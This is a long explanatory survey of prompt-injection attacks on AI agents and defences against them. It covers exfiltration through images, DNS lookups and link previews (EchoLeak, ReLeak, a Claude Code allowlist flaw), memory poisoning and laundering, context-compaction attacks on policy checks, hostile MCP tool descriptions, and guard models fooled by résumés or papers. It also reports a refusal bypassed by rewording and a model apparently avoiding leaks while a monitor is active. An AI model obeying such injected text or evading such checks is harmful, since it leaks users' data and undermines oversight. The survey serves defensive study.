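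The wording of the attack also made a large difference. In separate runs on a set of attacks that Mellafe Zuvic wrote himself, GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action in 28% of trials when the request was crude and in 100% when it seemed to be part of the task. Mistral Large's rate rose from 3% to 46%, but the rate for Latam-GPT in Spanish fell from 24% to 4%.

A shop that moved from a typical cheaper model to a typical flagship might cut attempted unauthorised calls by about two thirds. With the default code, its application would still run every remaining one, as long as the tool existed and the inputs had the right form.

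### Running the model's output as code

Some tools insert the model's text into code, such as a database query, a shell command or a line of a program. Once the model has read untrusted data, an attacker may control that text, but the developer may still think of it as the application's own because the model is part of the application.

Microsoft (May 2026) described two flaws of this general kind in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for agents. To demonstrate one of them, its researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework then pasted the city between quotation marks in a line of Python code and ran that line to filter the list of hotels. A manipulated model could supply a "city" that closed the quotation marks and continued with commands. The researchers used a single prompt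 to start a program on the machine running the agent.

The framework's developers had foreseen the danger, so they checked the finished line against a list of forbidden names and removed Python's built-in functions before running it. The researchers got past both measures because Python offers many ways to perform the same operation and the list did not cover them all. The CVE Program's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, classes the flaw as code injection and rates its severity 10 out of 10. An application was exposed only if it used this search function with the default settings and an attacker's text could reach its model.

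This is the same flaw as SQL injection, with the model's output in place of the text a visitor types into a search box. The fix for SQL injection is to treat input as data. That does not work inside the model, but it works here because code can compare a city name with the names in a table without running it. The repaired framework accepts a short list of harmless constructions, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and refuses most others. After a repair like this, hostile text might still make the agent search for the wrong city, but the city name would not run as code.

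In the other flaw, the trust boundary lay between the host computer and a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent could run code without touching the host. A helper function on the host copied files out of the sandbox, and a developer had accidentally marked it as a tool for the model. This let the model choose where on the host each file went, including the folder of programs that Windows starts when somebody logs in. An attacker could have had the model write a harmful program in the sandbox and copy it to that folder. The maintainers removed the marking, so only a developer's own code can call the function, and added a check on the destination.

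Microsoft concluded that the model had worked as designed in both cases by turning language into tool calls, and that developers must treat any tool input the model can influence as coming from an attacker. The same applies to text that an application displays, if the display can run code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also recounts an attack on the DeepSeek chat service in which a hostile file led the model to produce a script. The user's browser ran the script, which stole the token that kept the user logged in. The paper recommends keeping uploaded text strictly separate from code that the browser can run.

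## How does private data leave through a model that has read untrusted data?

The reviewer in the web shop wanted an order placed, but other attackers want information, such as a customer's address, a company's draft accounts or a password. An agent that can read this information for its user can also read it on an attacker's instructions. The attacker cannot see the user's screen, so the data still has to reach a place the attacker can see. Security engineers call this step exfiltration.

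### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible:

- The model has access to private data.
- Untrusted content can reach the model, by any route.
- The model can communicate outward in a way that could carry the data to an attacker.

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote mainly for people who assemble agents from ready-made tools. Each tool may look harmless on its own, but sometimes a single tool meets all three conditions. His example is a connector for the code-hosting service GitHub. It could read the user's private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes where outsiders would see them.

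Removing any one condition stops the theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads. A model without access to private data has nothing to leak, one that reads no untrusted content never receives the attacker's instructions, and one without an outward channel can collect the data but not send it out. The condition has to be removed completely, though. The three conditions also need not hold at the same time, because hostile text that ChatGPT saved in its memory feature could affect later conversations.

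Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection on his blog, that the outward channel is by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI restricts it in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that began to reach personal accounts in June 2026. The setting limits outgoing network requests by fixed rules, so no model has to judge whether a request is safe. OpenAI's security chief said it was "not meant for everyone" because it removes some functionality. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker trying to steal data.

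Lockdown Mode leaves other harm possible. OpenAI's help page, as Willison quotes it, warns that an injection in an uploaded file could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response". In the web shop, an assistant with no route to the attacker could still buy the coffee machine or delete the customer's account. Meta's Rule of Two, a later design guideline, covers such cases by grouping changes to the world with outward communication. Removing private data or untrusted text instead also leaves some harm possible. An agent without private data could still post an attacker's text under its user's name, and an agent that reads only trusted text could still email a file to the wrong person.

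### Requests that nobody counts as messages

An email tool is an obvious way for private data to leave, but Willison warns that the possible channels are almost limitless, because any web request can carry data. A web server's owner can record the full address of each request, including any text after the domain name. If a model writes an address on that server ending in a customer's phone number, the owner learns the number as soon as a program fetches the address, even if the page does not exist.

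Images are the best-known way for private data to leave. A chat answer includes an image as a web address, which the user's browser fetches without waiting for a click. Developers who allow this overlook that the display is a program that sends requests. Microsoft made a related mistake in Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send messages to its own user's inbox without approval. Although these messages went only to the user, Willison relays a finding from May 2026 that they could contain external images, so opening one could send private data, including working download links for the user's files, to an outside server.

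Link previews can leak private data before anyone clicks. Chat software fetches a page to show its title and description, so if a model has written private data into the link, the fetch sends that data to the server hosting the page. Developers wrongly trust the preview fetcher, which runs automatically without anyone's approval. The fetcher also helps attackers by bringing a stranger's title and description into the model's context window. *Silent Egress* traces this to the assumption that the web is a passive resource that software only reads.

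It is a mistake to judge a command safe only by what it does to the developer's computer, because a command that changes no files can still leak private data. One example is a command that tests whether another machine is reachable. To contact a machine by name, the computer must first look up the name's numeric address, and that query normally ends at a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore read any data that a model adds to the front of the domain name, even if a firewall blocks the connection that was supposed to follow.

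Data can leave even when the model cannot write its own addresses. In Claude's chat product, Anthropic allowed the page-fetching tool to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which stops the model from adding private data to an address, but it made an exception for links on pages the tool had already fetched. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had exploited the exception by building a site with one link per letter, so that the order in which Claude followed the links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Each choice among 26 links conveys up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits to the attacker's server. Anthropic removed the exception.

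### EchoLeak and its successors

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, files and chats. Outsiders cannot open it, but they can send an employee an email. In 2025 the security team Aim Labs, now part of Cato Networks, showed that this was enough to steal data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the data moved:

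1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions lets it through, because they read like instructions to the human recipient.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else. Copilot's search finds the email relevant and puts it in the context window beside internal material.
3. The model writes an answer that includes an image, with a sensitive item from the window in the image's address. A filter meant to remove external links misses it because of the way the model has written it.
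4. The employee's browser fetches the image. It may load images only from a list of approved domains, and the address belongs to a Microsoft Teams service on that list. The service fetches a further address on request, and so passes the data to the attacker's server.

The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything, so researchers call the attack "zero-click". It could expose anything in Copilot's context window, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses the model to reach privileged data, which makes the attack another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

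The browser enforced the rule as Microsoft had written it. The error was in the list of safe destinations, which included the Teams service because Microsoft owned it, even though the service would forward a request to a server Microsoft did not own.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

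Judging by later attacks, the repair closed particular channels but left the design in place. The list of approved image domains that Ravia published in 2025 included bing.com, Microsoft's search engine. A year later, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack that used Bing's image search to relay data to an attacker's server (WinBuzzer, *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw*, 2026). This attack did need one click, on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. It could take emails, calendar entries and files (The Next Web, *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*).

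On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel "one year after EchoLeak". Each attack starts with an email that may sit unread until the employee asks Copilot for something. The data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). The image request went through Bing, according to *ReLeak* (Nexo Causal, 2026). A sandbox also failed to block outbound traffic, although Microsoft had documented that it would.

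Microsoft patched the three on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that "too little progress has been made". The history supports this, though Cato sells defences against such attacks and so has an interest in saying it. Between the first repair and the last, outsiders' emails could still enter the same context window as a company's confidential data, and researchers kept finding new ways to get that data out.

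### A network command on the safe list

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works on a developer's own computer. In 2025 it could read any file in the current project without asking. It asked for approval before running most commands, but not those on a list that Anthropic considered harmless.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, written by the researcher who found the flaw, describes how he located this list in the program and asked Claude Code itself to look for weaknesses in it. Claude Code picked out four network commands, all of which look up domain names. In his demonstration, the source was text in a code file that Claude Code had been analysing. The model took an API key, which works as a password between programs, from another file in the project. The sink was a network command on the list. Claude Code put the key in a domain name and ran the command without asking the developer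 for approval, and the lookup carried the key to the researcher's server.

Claude refused his more direct attempts, so its training gave some protection. But he got past it by rewording the request, and there was no other check to stop him.

The researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic had fixed it by 6 June, in version 1.0.4. NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, attributes it to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". He had proposed taking the four commands off the list, so that a person would have to approve each use. That kind of repair closes one channel, but the agent still reads strangers' text alongside the developer's secrets, and the remaining commands on the list still run without approval.

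The same error already existed elsewhere in the product. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) records that Claude Code's page-fetching tool had pre-approved all of huggingface.co, where outsiders can publish their own models, so an attacker's pages there were approved too. The flaw lasted from version 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, beginning before the 2025 repair and continuing long after it.

Anthropic has also made a broader change to Claude Code's design. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a network sandbox that sends all of Claude Code's outbound traffic through a local checkpoint, which blocks traffic to any host not on an approved list. Whether data can leave then depends on where it is going, regardless of which command sends it. However, the researcher Aonan Guan reported two ways around the checkpoint.

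### Counting leaks at the network

Safety testers often read a model's answers, but in both EchoLeak and the Claude Code attack the data left by another route. *Silent Egress*, a set of experiments published by eBay researchers in February 2026, instead counted the requests that reached an attacker's server.

The experiment used a small agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, an openly available model, with a secret in its context window. The user always asked for a summary of a web page, which the agent's software fetched automatically. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address. The researchers put this instruction in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. They delivered the page either directly or through redirects, and had the agent send the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

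All or part of the secret leaked in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a check on the answer would have missed the theft. The agent sent nothing to the attacker's server in 120 control runs with ordinary pages.

Splitting the secret across requests made the attack less reliable but harder to detect. In each combination, between 60% and 90% of split runs leaked, compared with at least 96.7% of runs that sent the secret whole. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26.3% of split runs, compared with 96.7% of the others. A filter that inspects one request at a time could easily mistake a four-character fragment for routine traffic.

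The team then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, again with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs with an attempted leak | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to treat web content as data | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and markers | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |

With the list of permitted domains in place, the model still tried to leak the secret every time, but ordinary code refused every request. Results for some of the other filters are less convincing. One filter blocked every leak, but partly because it rejected addresses containing words such as "collect", which the team's own attack pages used. With another, which looked for random-seeming text, the model stopped attempting leaks. The paper suggests that the model avoids such text when a monitor is active,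 but it does not explain how the model would detect a filter that acts only on finished requests.

The 88.1% success rate is weak evidence about the products of late 2026, because the researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by using a secret in plain view, minimal instructions and a single small model. They argue that larger models might do worse, since such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they did not test any. Willison relays a contrary result from a July 2026 evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's automatic approval mode. The finding that a harmless answer can accompany a theft does not depend on the success rate, because the answer and the request are separate outputs.

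The test of the domain list was also easy, since the attacker's domain was not on it. *Silent Egress* acknowledges that real attackers can go through trusted sites, as EchoLeak did. Sometimes the trusted site does not need to relay the data to another site. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, restricted outbound traffic to a list of domains that included Anthropic's own. Willison describes how the security company PromptArmor got past this restriction in January 2026 by having the agent upload the user's files to Anthropic under an attacker's account, from which the attacker could download them. To stop this, the code would have had to check whose account was receiving the files.

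## What goes wrong when a model's output is stored or passed to another model?

In most of the thefts described so far, the attacker's own text was in the context window, and code could have recorded which web page or email it came from. But applications also save what a model writes and reuse it as a memory, a summary of a long conversation or a request to another model. The reused text may no longer contain the attacker's wording or any sign that a stranger contributed to it.

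### How a web page becomes the agent's own note

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the example of an agent that saves notes while researching a task:

1. The agent reads a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever anyone mentions backups. The application has just fetched the page, so it knows that the text came from the web.
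2. The agent rewrites the page in its own words and saves the result. The memory store now holds a note written by the agent, with no link to the page.
3. Weeks later, in an unrelated session, the user asks about backups. The application puts the note in the context window, and the agent sends out the customer list.

The record of origin disappears at step 2, so the least-trusted-input rule gives the wrong answer at step 3, when the web page's label is no longer in the context window. Searching the note for suspicious wording may not help. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a summary can lose the openly malicious language and keep the trigger.

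Louck calls this laundering and describes two other ways it can happen. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker supplied, or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places so that it seems independently confirmed.

Even a true statement that contains no instruction can be laundered. "The user lives in Seattle" might come from the user, who is entitled to change their own profile, or from a stranger's document. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, used 350 pairs of conversations to test whether memories preserve this difference. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a claim. In the other, the claim came from a tool or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. The team tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models, and 48 of the 49 combinations recorded some of the outside claims as facts about the user or as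 the user's own decisions. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it saved none of the outside claims.

On average, the models gave 17.8% of the outside claims too much authority, kept 8.2% with their source intact and left out the rest. The first figure is low mostly because the models left out so many claims. When the team made one of the memory writers keep every claim, the error rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the source cut it to 9.9%.

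Zhan and colleagues then gave agents memories with no record of their source and asked for tasks that depended on them. The agents had no way to tell whether the user had authorised an action, and they took it in 50.3% of the cases where the user had not and 49.4% of the cases where the user had. This kind of failure doesn't require an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes agents whose own memories record permissions that nobody gave.

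### ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to most customers that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The model saves a memory through a tool call, and the application adds saved memories to later conversations. Johann Rehberger, who also found the Claude Code flaw, used this feature in an attack he named SpAIware.

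Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack that began when a user of the macOS app had ChatGPT read a hostile website or document. The text led the model to save a memory instructing it to send every conversation from then on to Rehberger's server, through the address of an invisible image in its answers. Because ChatGPT stored memories separately from the conversation, the instruction outlasted the session and was present at the start of every new chat, even if the user never visited the website again.

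The design had no boundary between text from the web and the memory store. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that memory is presumably a trusted record of the user's preferences, so third-party data should not have been able to change it. A known weakness in the app made the theft possible. OpenAI's check for unsafe image addresses ran in each client program, and the macOS app shipped without it.

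Rehberger reported in May 2024 that a website could plant memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration that also stole data. In September OpenAI closed the image channel that carried the data out of the macOS app, but a website could still write to memory, and planted memories could still mislead the user.

### Four ways into memory

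Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study from June 2026, identify four channels through which an agent writes to its long-term memory:

- It obeys an explicit command to remember something, as in SpAIware.
- Its developer has told it to save whatever seems relevant, and it judges that a stranger's text qualifies.
- It summarises its history when the context window fills up or the session ends.
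- It turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

They trace the danger to nine weaknesses: two in the model, two in the developer's prompts and five in the surrounding system. The model confuses instructions with data and loses track of which source supplied what. The prompts are vague about what to save and don't ask the model to keep trusted and untrusted material separate in a summary. The system usually stores the model's output without checking it. An attacker can also pad a document so that the context window fills up and the agent writes its summary while the hostile text is present. An agent that refines its own skills counts each error-free run of a poisoned skill as evidence that the skill works.

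The team tested six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In this table, "saved" is the share of attacks that reached memory, and "followed" is the share of those that then influenced a later session:

| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed | HERMES: saved | HERMES: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
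| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until the summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact presented as ordinary knowledge | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

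Multiplying the two rates in the second row gives this attack's overall success rate, about 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on HERMES. Both systems used the same model, so the difference comes from their design. HERMES saves to memory more freely, and it copies its memory into the developer's instructions at the start of each session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent runs a search.

Dash and colleagues tested four filters built to detect prompt injection, which caught only some of the attacks. The best, PromptArmor, detected 84.4% of the attacks with an explicit sign, such as a command, but 42.5% of those without one. An attack without such a sign might be a network guide that describes re-entering a password on a certain website as standard procedure. Retraining the filters on memory attacks helped little.

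The rates come from one model and a simplified set-up. For email, Slack and web pages, the team put the hostile text directly into the context window in a labelled block and told the model to treat it as untrusted.

### When an agent summarises its own history

Programming agents often work for longer than a context window allows. When the window fills, a model summarises the earlier conversation and the agent continues from the summary, a process called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (November 2026), Fei, Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Every time, the application inserted the summary as a user message, even though the summary combined words from the user, the tools and anyone else whose text the agent had read.

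Putting a summary where the user's request is read can undermine a policy check that takes its rules from that request. Progent, one such system, has a model turn the request into a list of permitted tool calls, which ordinary code then enforces. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because the list made from the user's question doesn't permit one. The conversation is then compacted into a summary that lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and permits one transfer, to the attacker's account.

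Fei and colleagues confirmed that the position of the summary caused the error. In 30 runs of banking tasks, putting the summary in the user's position produced a policy naming the attacker's account 16 times. When they supplied the same summaries as tool results, no policy changed in 28 runs.

Warnings in the summary helped mainly against crude attacks. When a summary kept the attacker's account or address, the new policy named it in 7 of 230 cases if the summary also used a word such as "suspicious" or "untrusted", and in 349 of 536 cases if it did not. Two recent models flagged injected instructions in 219 of 220 summaries but rarely flagged an account number presented as plain data. In one test, the user had given the landlord's account, a forged notice stated a different one, and after compaction the user asked to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the forged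 account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

A better summarising prompt cannot fully solve this. Suppose a policy check allows payment to the account in a genuine record with probability $p_L$ and to the account in a forged one with probability $p_A$. Fei and colleagues prove that if the check sees only text, with nothing else to show who wrote it, then

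$$p_L - p_A \le TV(P_L, P_A)$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the distributions of everything it reads in the two cases, and TV is the distance between them, as in the earlier argument about embeddings. A forger who copies the style of genuine notices perfectly brings TV to zero, and the check then accepts forgeries as often as real notices.

Their remedy gives the agent and the policy check different inputs. The application attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and carries the tagged messages through compaction word for word. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy check uses only the tagged messages. In 40 attacked runs with the summary in the user's position, this cut completed attacks from 7 to 0 and raised completed tasks from 9 to 13. If a message is missing or out of order, the check permits nothing, so an attacker could stop the work but not redirect the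 permissions. The remedy cannot protect a user who asks the agent to pay whichever account a notice gives.

Claude Code and Codex do not use Progent. The researchers had Progent write a new policy for each request, whereas Progent's own integrations write one per session. Later summaries cannot change a policy written once per session, but such a policy let the agent finish the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when each request got a new policy. Codex has its own reviewer, which since 15 October 2026 has treated summaries as the assistant's words. When the researchers rewrote a saved summary to include a false payment order, the older version of the reviewer approved 5 of 33 calls and the newer version approved none.

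### From one model to another

NCC Group extends the least-trusted-input rule to chains of models, so if one model has read untrusted data, a second model that reads its output deserves no more trust than the first. The two can be the same model at different points in a conversation. For example, a hostile review could make the shopping assistant include an injection in its own summary, which the assistant then reads later in the conversation.

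A handover between agents can hide where text came from. Claude Code can delegate part of a job to a sub-agent. In the 78 sub-agent transcripts that Fei and colleagues examined, the parent agent wrote the opening prompt and the application delivered it as a user message. A parent that has read a hostile page could therefore pass on an attacker's instruction with the authority of a user's request. Fei and colleagues have not yet measured attacks through delegation, but they did test smolagents, an agent library that presents tool output as user messages by default. In a banking test, all 16 policies that Progent wrote from these messages named the attacker, and 11 runs completed the attacker's action.

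### Tool descriptions from outsiders

Developers usually write the descriptions of their own tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, lets the operator of each service supply the descriptions instead. An outsider's text then enters the context window as part of the agent's instructions for using its tools.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the danger with Cursor, a programming tool, connected to a user's WhatsApp account and to an attacker's service:

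1. The attacker's service offers a tool that returns a fact of the day. Its description is harmless, and the user approves it.
2. The next time the service starts, it supplies a different description. This one contains an instruction to redirect every outgoing WhatsApp message to the attacker's number, with the user's earlier chats attached.
3. When the agent next sends a WhatsApp message, it follows that instruction, and the chat history goes to the attacker through WhatsApp itself.

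The agent never needs to call the fact tool, so sandboxing the attacker's service would not help. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi", with the stolen chats out of sight to the right.

The user had approved the first description, but the application applied that approval to whatever the service sent later. Some applications show a description at installation, but Invariant Labs found that they do not tell the user when it changes. An application could keep a copy of the approved text, compare it with the current description at each start, and ask for approval again if the two differ. This would not protect someone who approves a hostile description without understanding it. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a hostile description that takes effect only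 when the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you".

Invariant Labs also stole a user's WhatsApp contacts without a hostile service, by sending the user a message that the agent later read. This took more effort than using a hostile service. The company suggests one possible reason is that models treat tool results as less authoritative than tool descriptions. If so, an outsider gains influence just by writing the description.

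### Keeping the label on the text

The common repair is to label text when it arrives and make every summary, memory or message derived from it inherit the label. In Louck's design, the label depends on the channel that delivered the text and never on its wording. If D(x) is the authority of an item x, and τ is any rewriting that an attacker can bring about, the design requires

$$D(\tau(x)) \le D(x)$$

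so an agent's note about a web page remains untrusted however harmless it sounds. The agent may still mention the note in an answer. To make a payment based on it, the agent needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact payment.

Across eight models, laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and never with this one. The zero success rate largely follows from the design, since Louck assumes that the labels are correct on arrival. The defence also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 96% to 77% when there was no way to raise an item's authority. Adding one restored the share, but users must then confirm any important action that lacks two trusted sources. The system also has to store each item's origin and a log that grows with every decision.

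Labels can also be too restrictive. Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the lowest rank of anything in the conversation that produced it, which is the simplest form of the least-trusted-input rule. Unauthorised and authorised actions both fell to 5.1%. In a finer method, a model chose the message that best supported each memory, and fixed code then assigned a label based on that message's source. In a test of the whole process, this cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero and left authorised ones at about 40%. However, the labels now depended on a model that reads untrusted data, and it gave 0.6% of memories too much authority. The test cases were not tuned to deceive that model, so its error rate under a deliberate attack could be higher.

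For sensitive operations, NCC Group recommends that models that can act never receive the output of a model that has read untrusted data. The shop could show its customer a summary of the reviews and leave only a placeholder in the buying model's history. A customer who then asks for "the quieter one" may have to pick it from a list, because the buying model never received the summary.

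## What goes wrong when a model serves as the security check?

Keeping untrusted text away from every model that can act requires redesigning the application. It is quicker to leave the shopping assistant as it is and add a guard model, a second model that inspects the assistant's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks whatever looks like an attack.

A guard model that searches the kettle reviews for hidden orders has the hostile review in its context window, so the reviewer's words can affect its verdict just as they can affect the assistant's tool call. By the least-trusted-input rule, the verdict deserves no more trust than the reviewer does. The reviewer now has to get past two models, and might try adding a line that tells the guard the shop's staff have already approved the review.

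*WARD* (2026) presents a guard for agents that browse the web, and calls attacks aimed at the guard itself "prompt injection on guard". It adds messages to the guard to 10,500 malicious training examples, so that the guard learns to treat them as a warning sign. This should help against messages that are recognisably meant for a guard, but an attacker can leave those out and make the whole text look ordinary.

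*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also notes that a guard model has no specification of what it should allow. Engineers can't compare it with one, as they can an ordinary policy check, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy consistently.

### What the guard reads

Some guard models read the untrusted text itself. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes one that examines each web page, as a screenshot and as code, while the agent works on the same page. The agent's next action goes ahead if the guard approves it or a person overrides the guard's refusal. The guard isn't responsible for completing the user's task, so that goal cannot bias its decisions. But anyone who can write part of the page controls some of the guard's input.

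Another kind of guard reads only the user's request and the agent's proposed action. This keeps the hostile review out of its input, and an order for a coffee machine looks odd when the user only asked about a kettle. But the attacker can still influence which tool the agent calls and what values it passes. If one of those values is free text, such as the body of an email, it can carry the attacker's wording to the guard.

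An action can also reveal too little for a guard model to judge it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built pop-ups with an innocent button, such as "Continue", whose destination was in the page's code but not on the screen. A guard that sees only the click and a screenshot cannot tell that the button leads to an attacker's site. Giving the guard the page's code would show it the address, but also more of the attacker's text.

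A guard may instead read the first model's explanation of its decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) shows the weakness of this approach in an experiment on hiring software. Four models screened résumés and gave reasons for their decisions. The researchers then tried to change those decisions through requests from staff who lacked the necessary authority or through instructions hidden in the résumés. Of 2,191 attempts, 93 succeeded, and in all 93 the justification also acquired new faults. In one case, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" and rewrote its reasons to match.

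A guard model that read only those reasons would conclude that the candidate was qualified. To find the fault, it would have to compare the reasons with the résumé, which would again expose a model to the attacker's text.

### When the verdict is all the attacker wants

The job applicant in David C's example, who hid a line in a CV, only needed the model to give a false verdict, without calling any tool. The same is true when a model grades an essay, reviews a research paper or decides whether a program is malicious, because the person who supplied the material has an interest in the result.

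In May 2026, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, proposed a condition for such decisions, which they call judgment integrity. If q is the user's request, d the material and J the verdict, then

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

for every addition δ that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not change the answer of someone who reasoned correctly. A paper that praises itself has the same technical content as one that does not, so it should get the same score. The condition therefore covers flattery and misleading emphasis as well as commands. Limits on tool calls cannot enforce it, because a model that gives a bad paper a good score has made no forbidden call. The condition is a goal rather than a method, and applying it requires agreement about what is relevant.

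In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, all with five years' experience. They added the sentence "This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate" to one résumé. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that applicant up by 4.2 places on average, and GPT-4o-mini by 0.6. When the résumé instead included an explicit instruction to rank the applicant above all others, GPT-4o-mini moved the applicant up by 2.4 places.

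When half of the applicants had ten years' experience, the same instruction moved an applicant with five years' experience up 6.5 places in DeepSeek's ranking. Among equally qualified applicants, the advantage shrank as more of them used the instruction, and it almost disappeared when eight in ten did. The effects may differ in size for other jobs or newer models.

Results for other kinds of judge also depend heavily on the model:

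- Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, hid one instruction in each of 898 research papers, using a font that showed human readers a harmless notice. Among papers that Gemini-3-Flash had originally scored below 8 out of 10, it raised 71% to 8 or more. GPT-5.4 did so for less than 2%, though the team did not tune the instruction to each model.
- *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a small test with GPT-4.1 and no protective instructions. A line demanding full marks added an average of 6.43 points to 100 essays, on a 27-point scale.

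Job applicants already hide text in their résumés. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector found hidden text in 2,030 of them, or about 1%. The text was typically tiny or the same colour as the page. More than 90% of these résumés contained no hidden instructions, only extra skills, experience or other job-related words. The count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. Some date from 2019, when applicants were probably targeting keyword-matching software.

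The team also tried three general-purpose guards on 10,000 of the résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor, which had caught most of the explicit attacks on agents' memories, found seven of the 100, and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged more than 90% of all the résumés. A hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills, so a guard that examines only the words has little evidence for detecting it.

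The team's own detector first applies fixed rules about the size, colour and visibility of the text, which an applicant cannot get around by rewording. It then sends only the suspicious excerpts to a model. About 86% of the résumés the detector flagged contained deliberate manipulation, and each check cost about a hundredth of a cent. The detector would not catch a boast printed in ordinary type.

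Attackers also put text in malicious software to influence the models that inspect it. The security company Koi found a JavaScript package containing an assurance that the code was trustworthy, in a sentence the program never used. Koi does not know whether the sentence fooled any scanner. Check Point's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that a similar attempt failed against some models.

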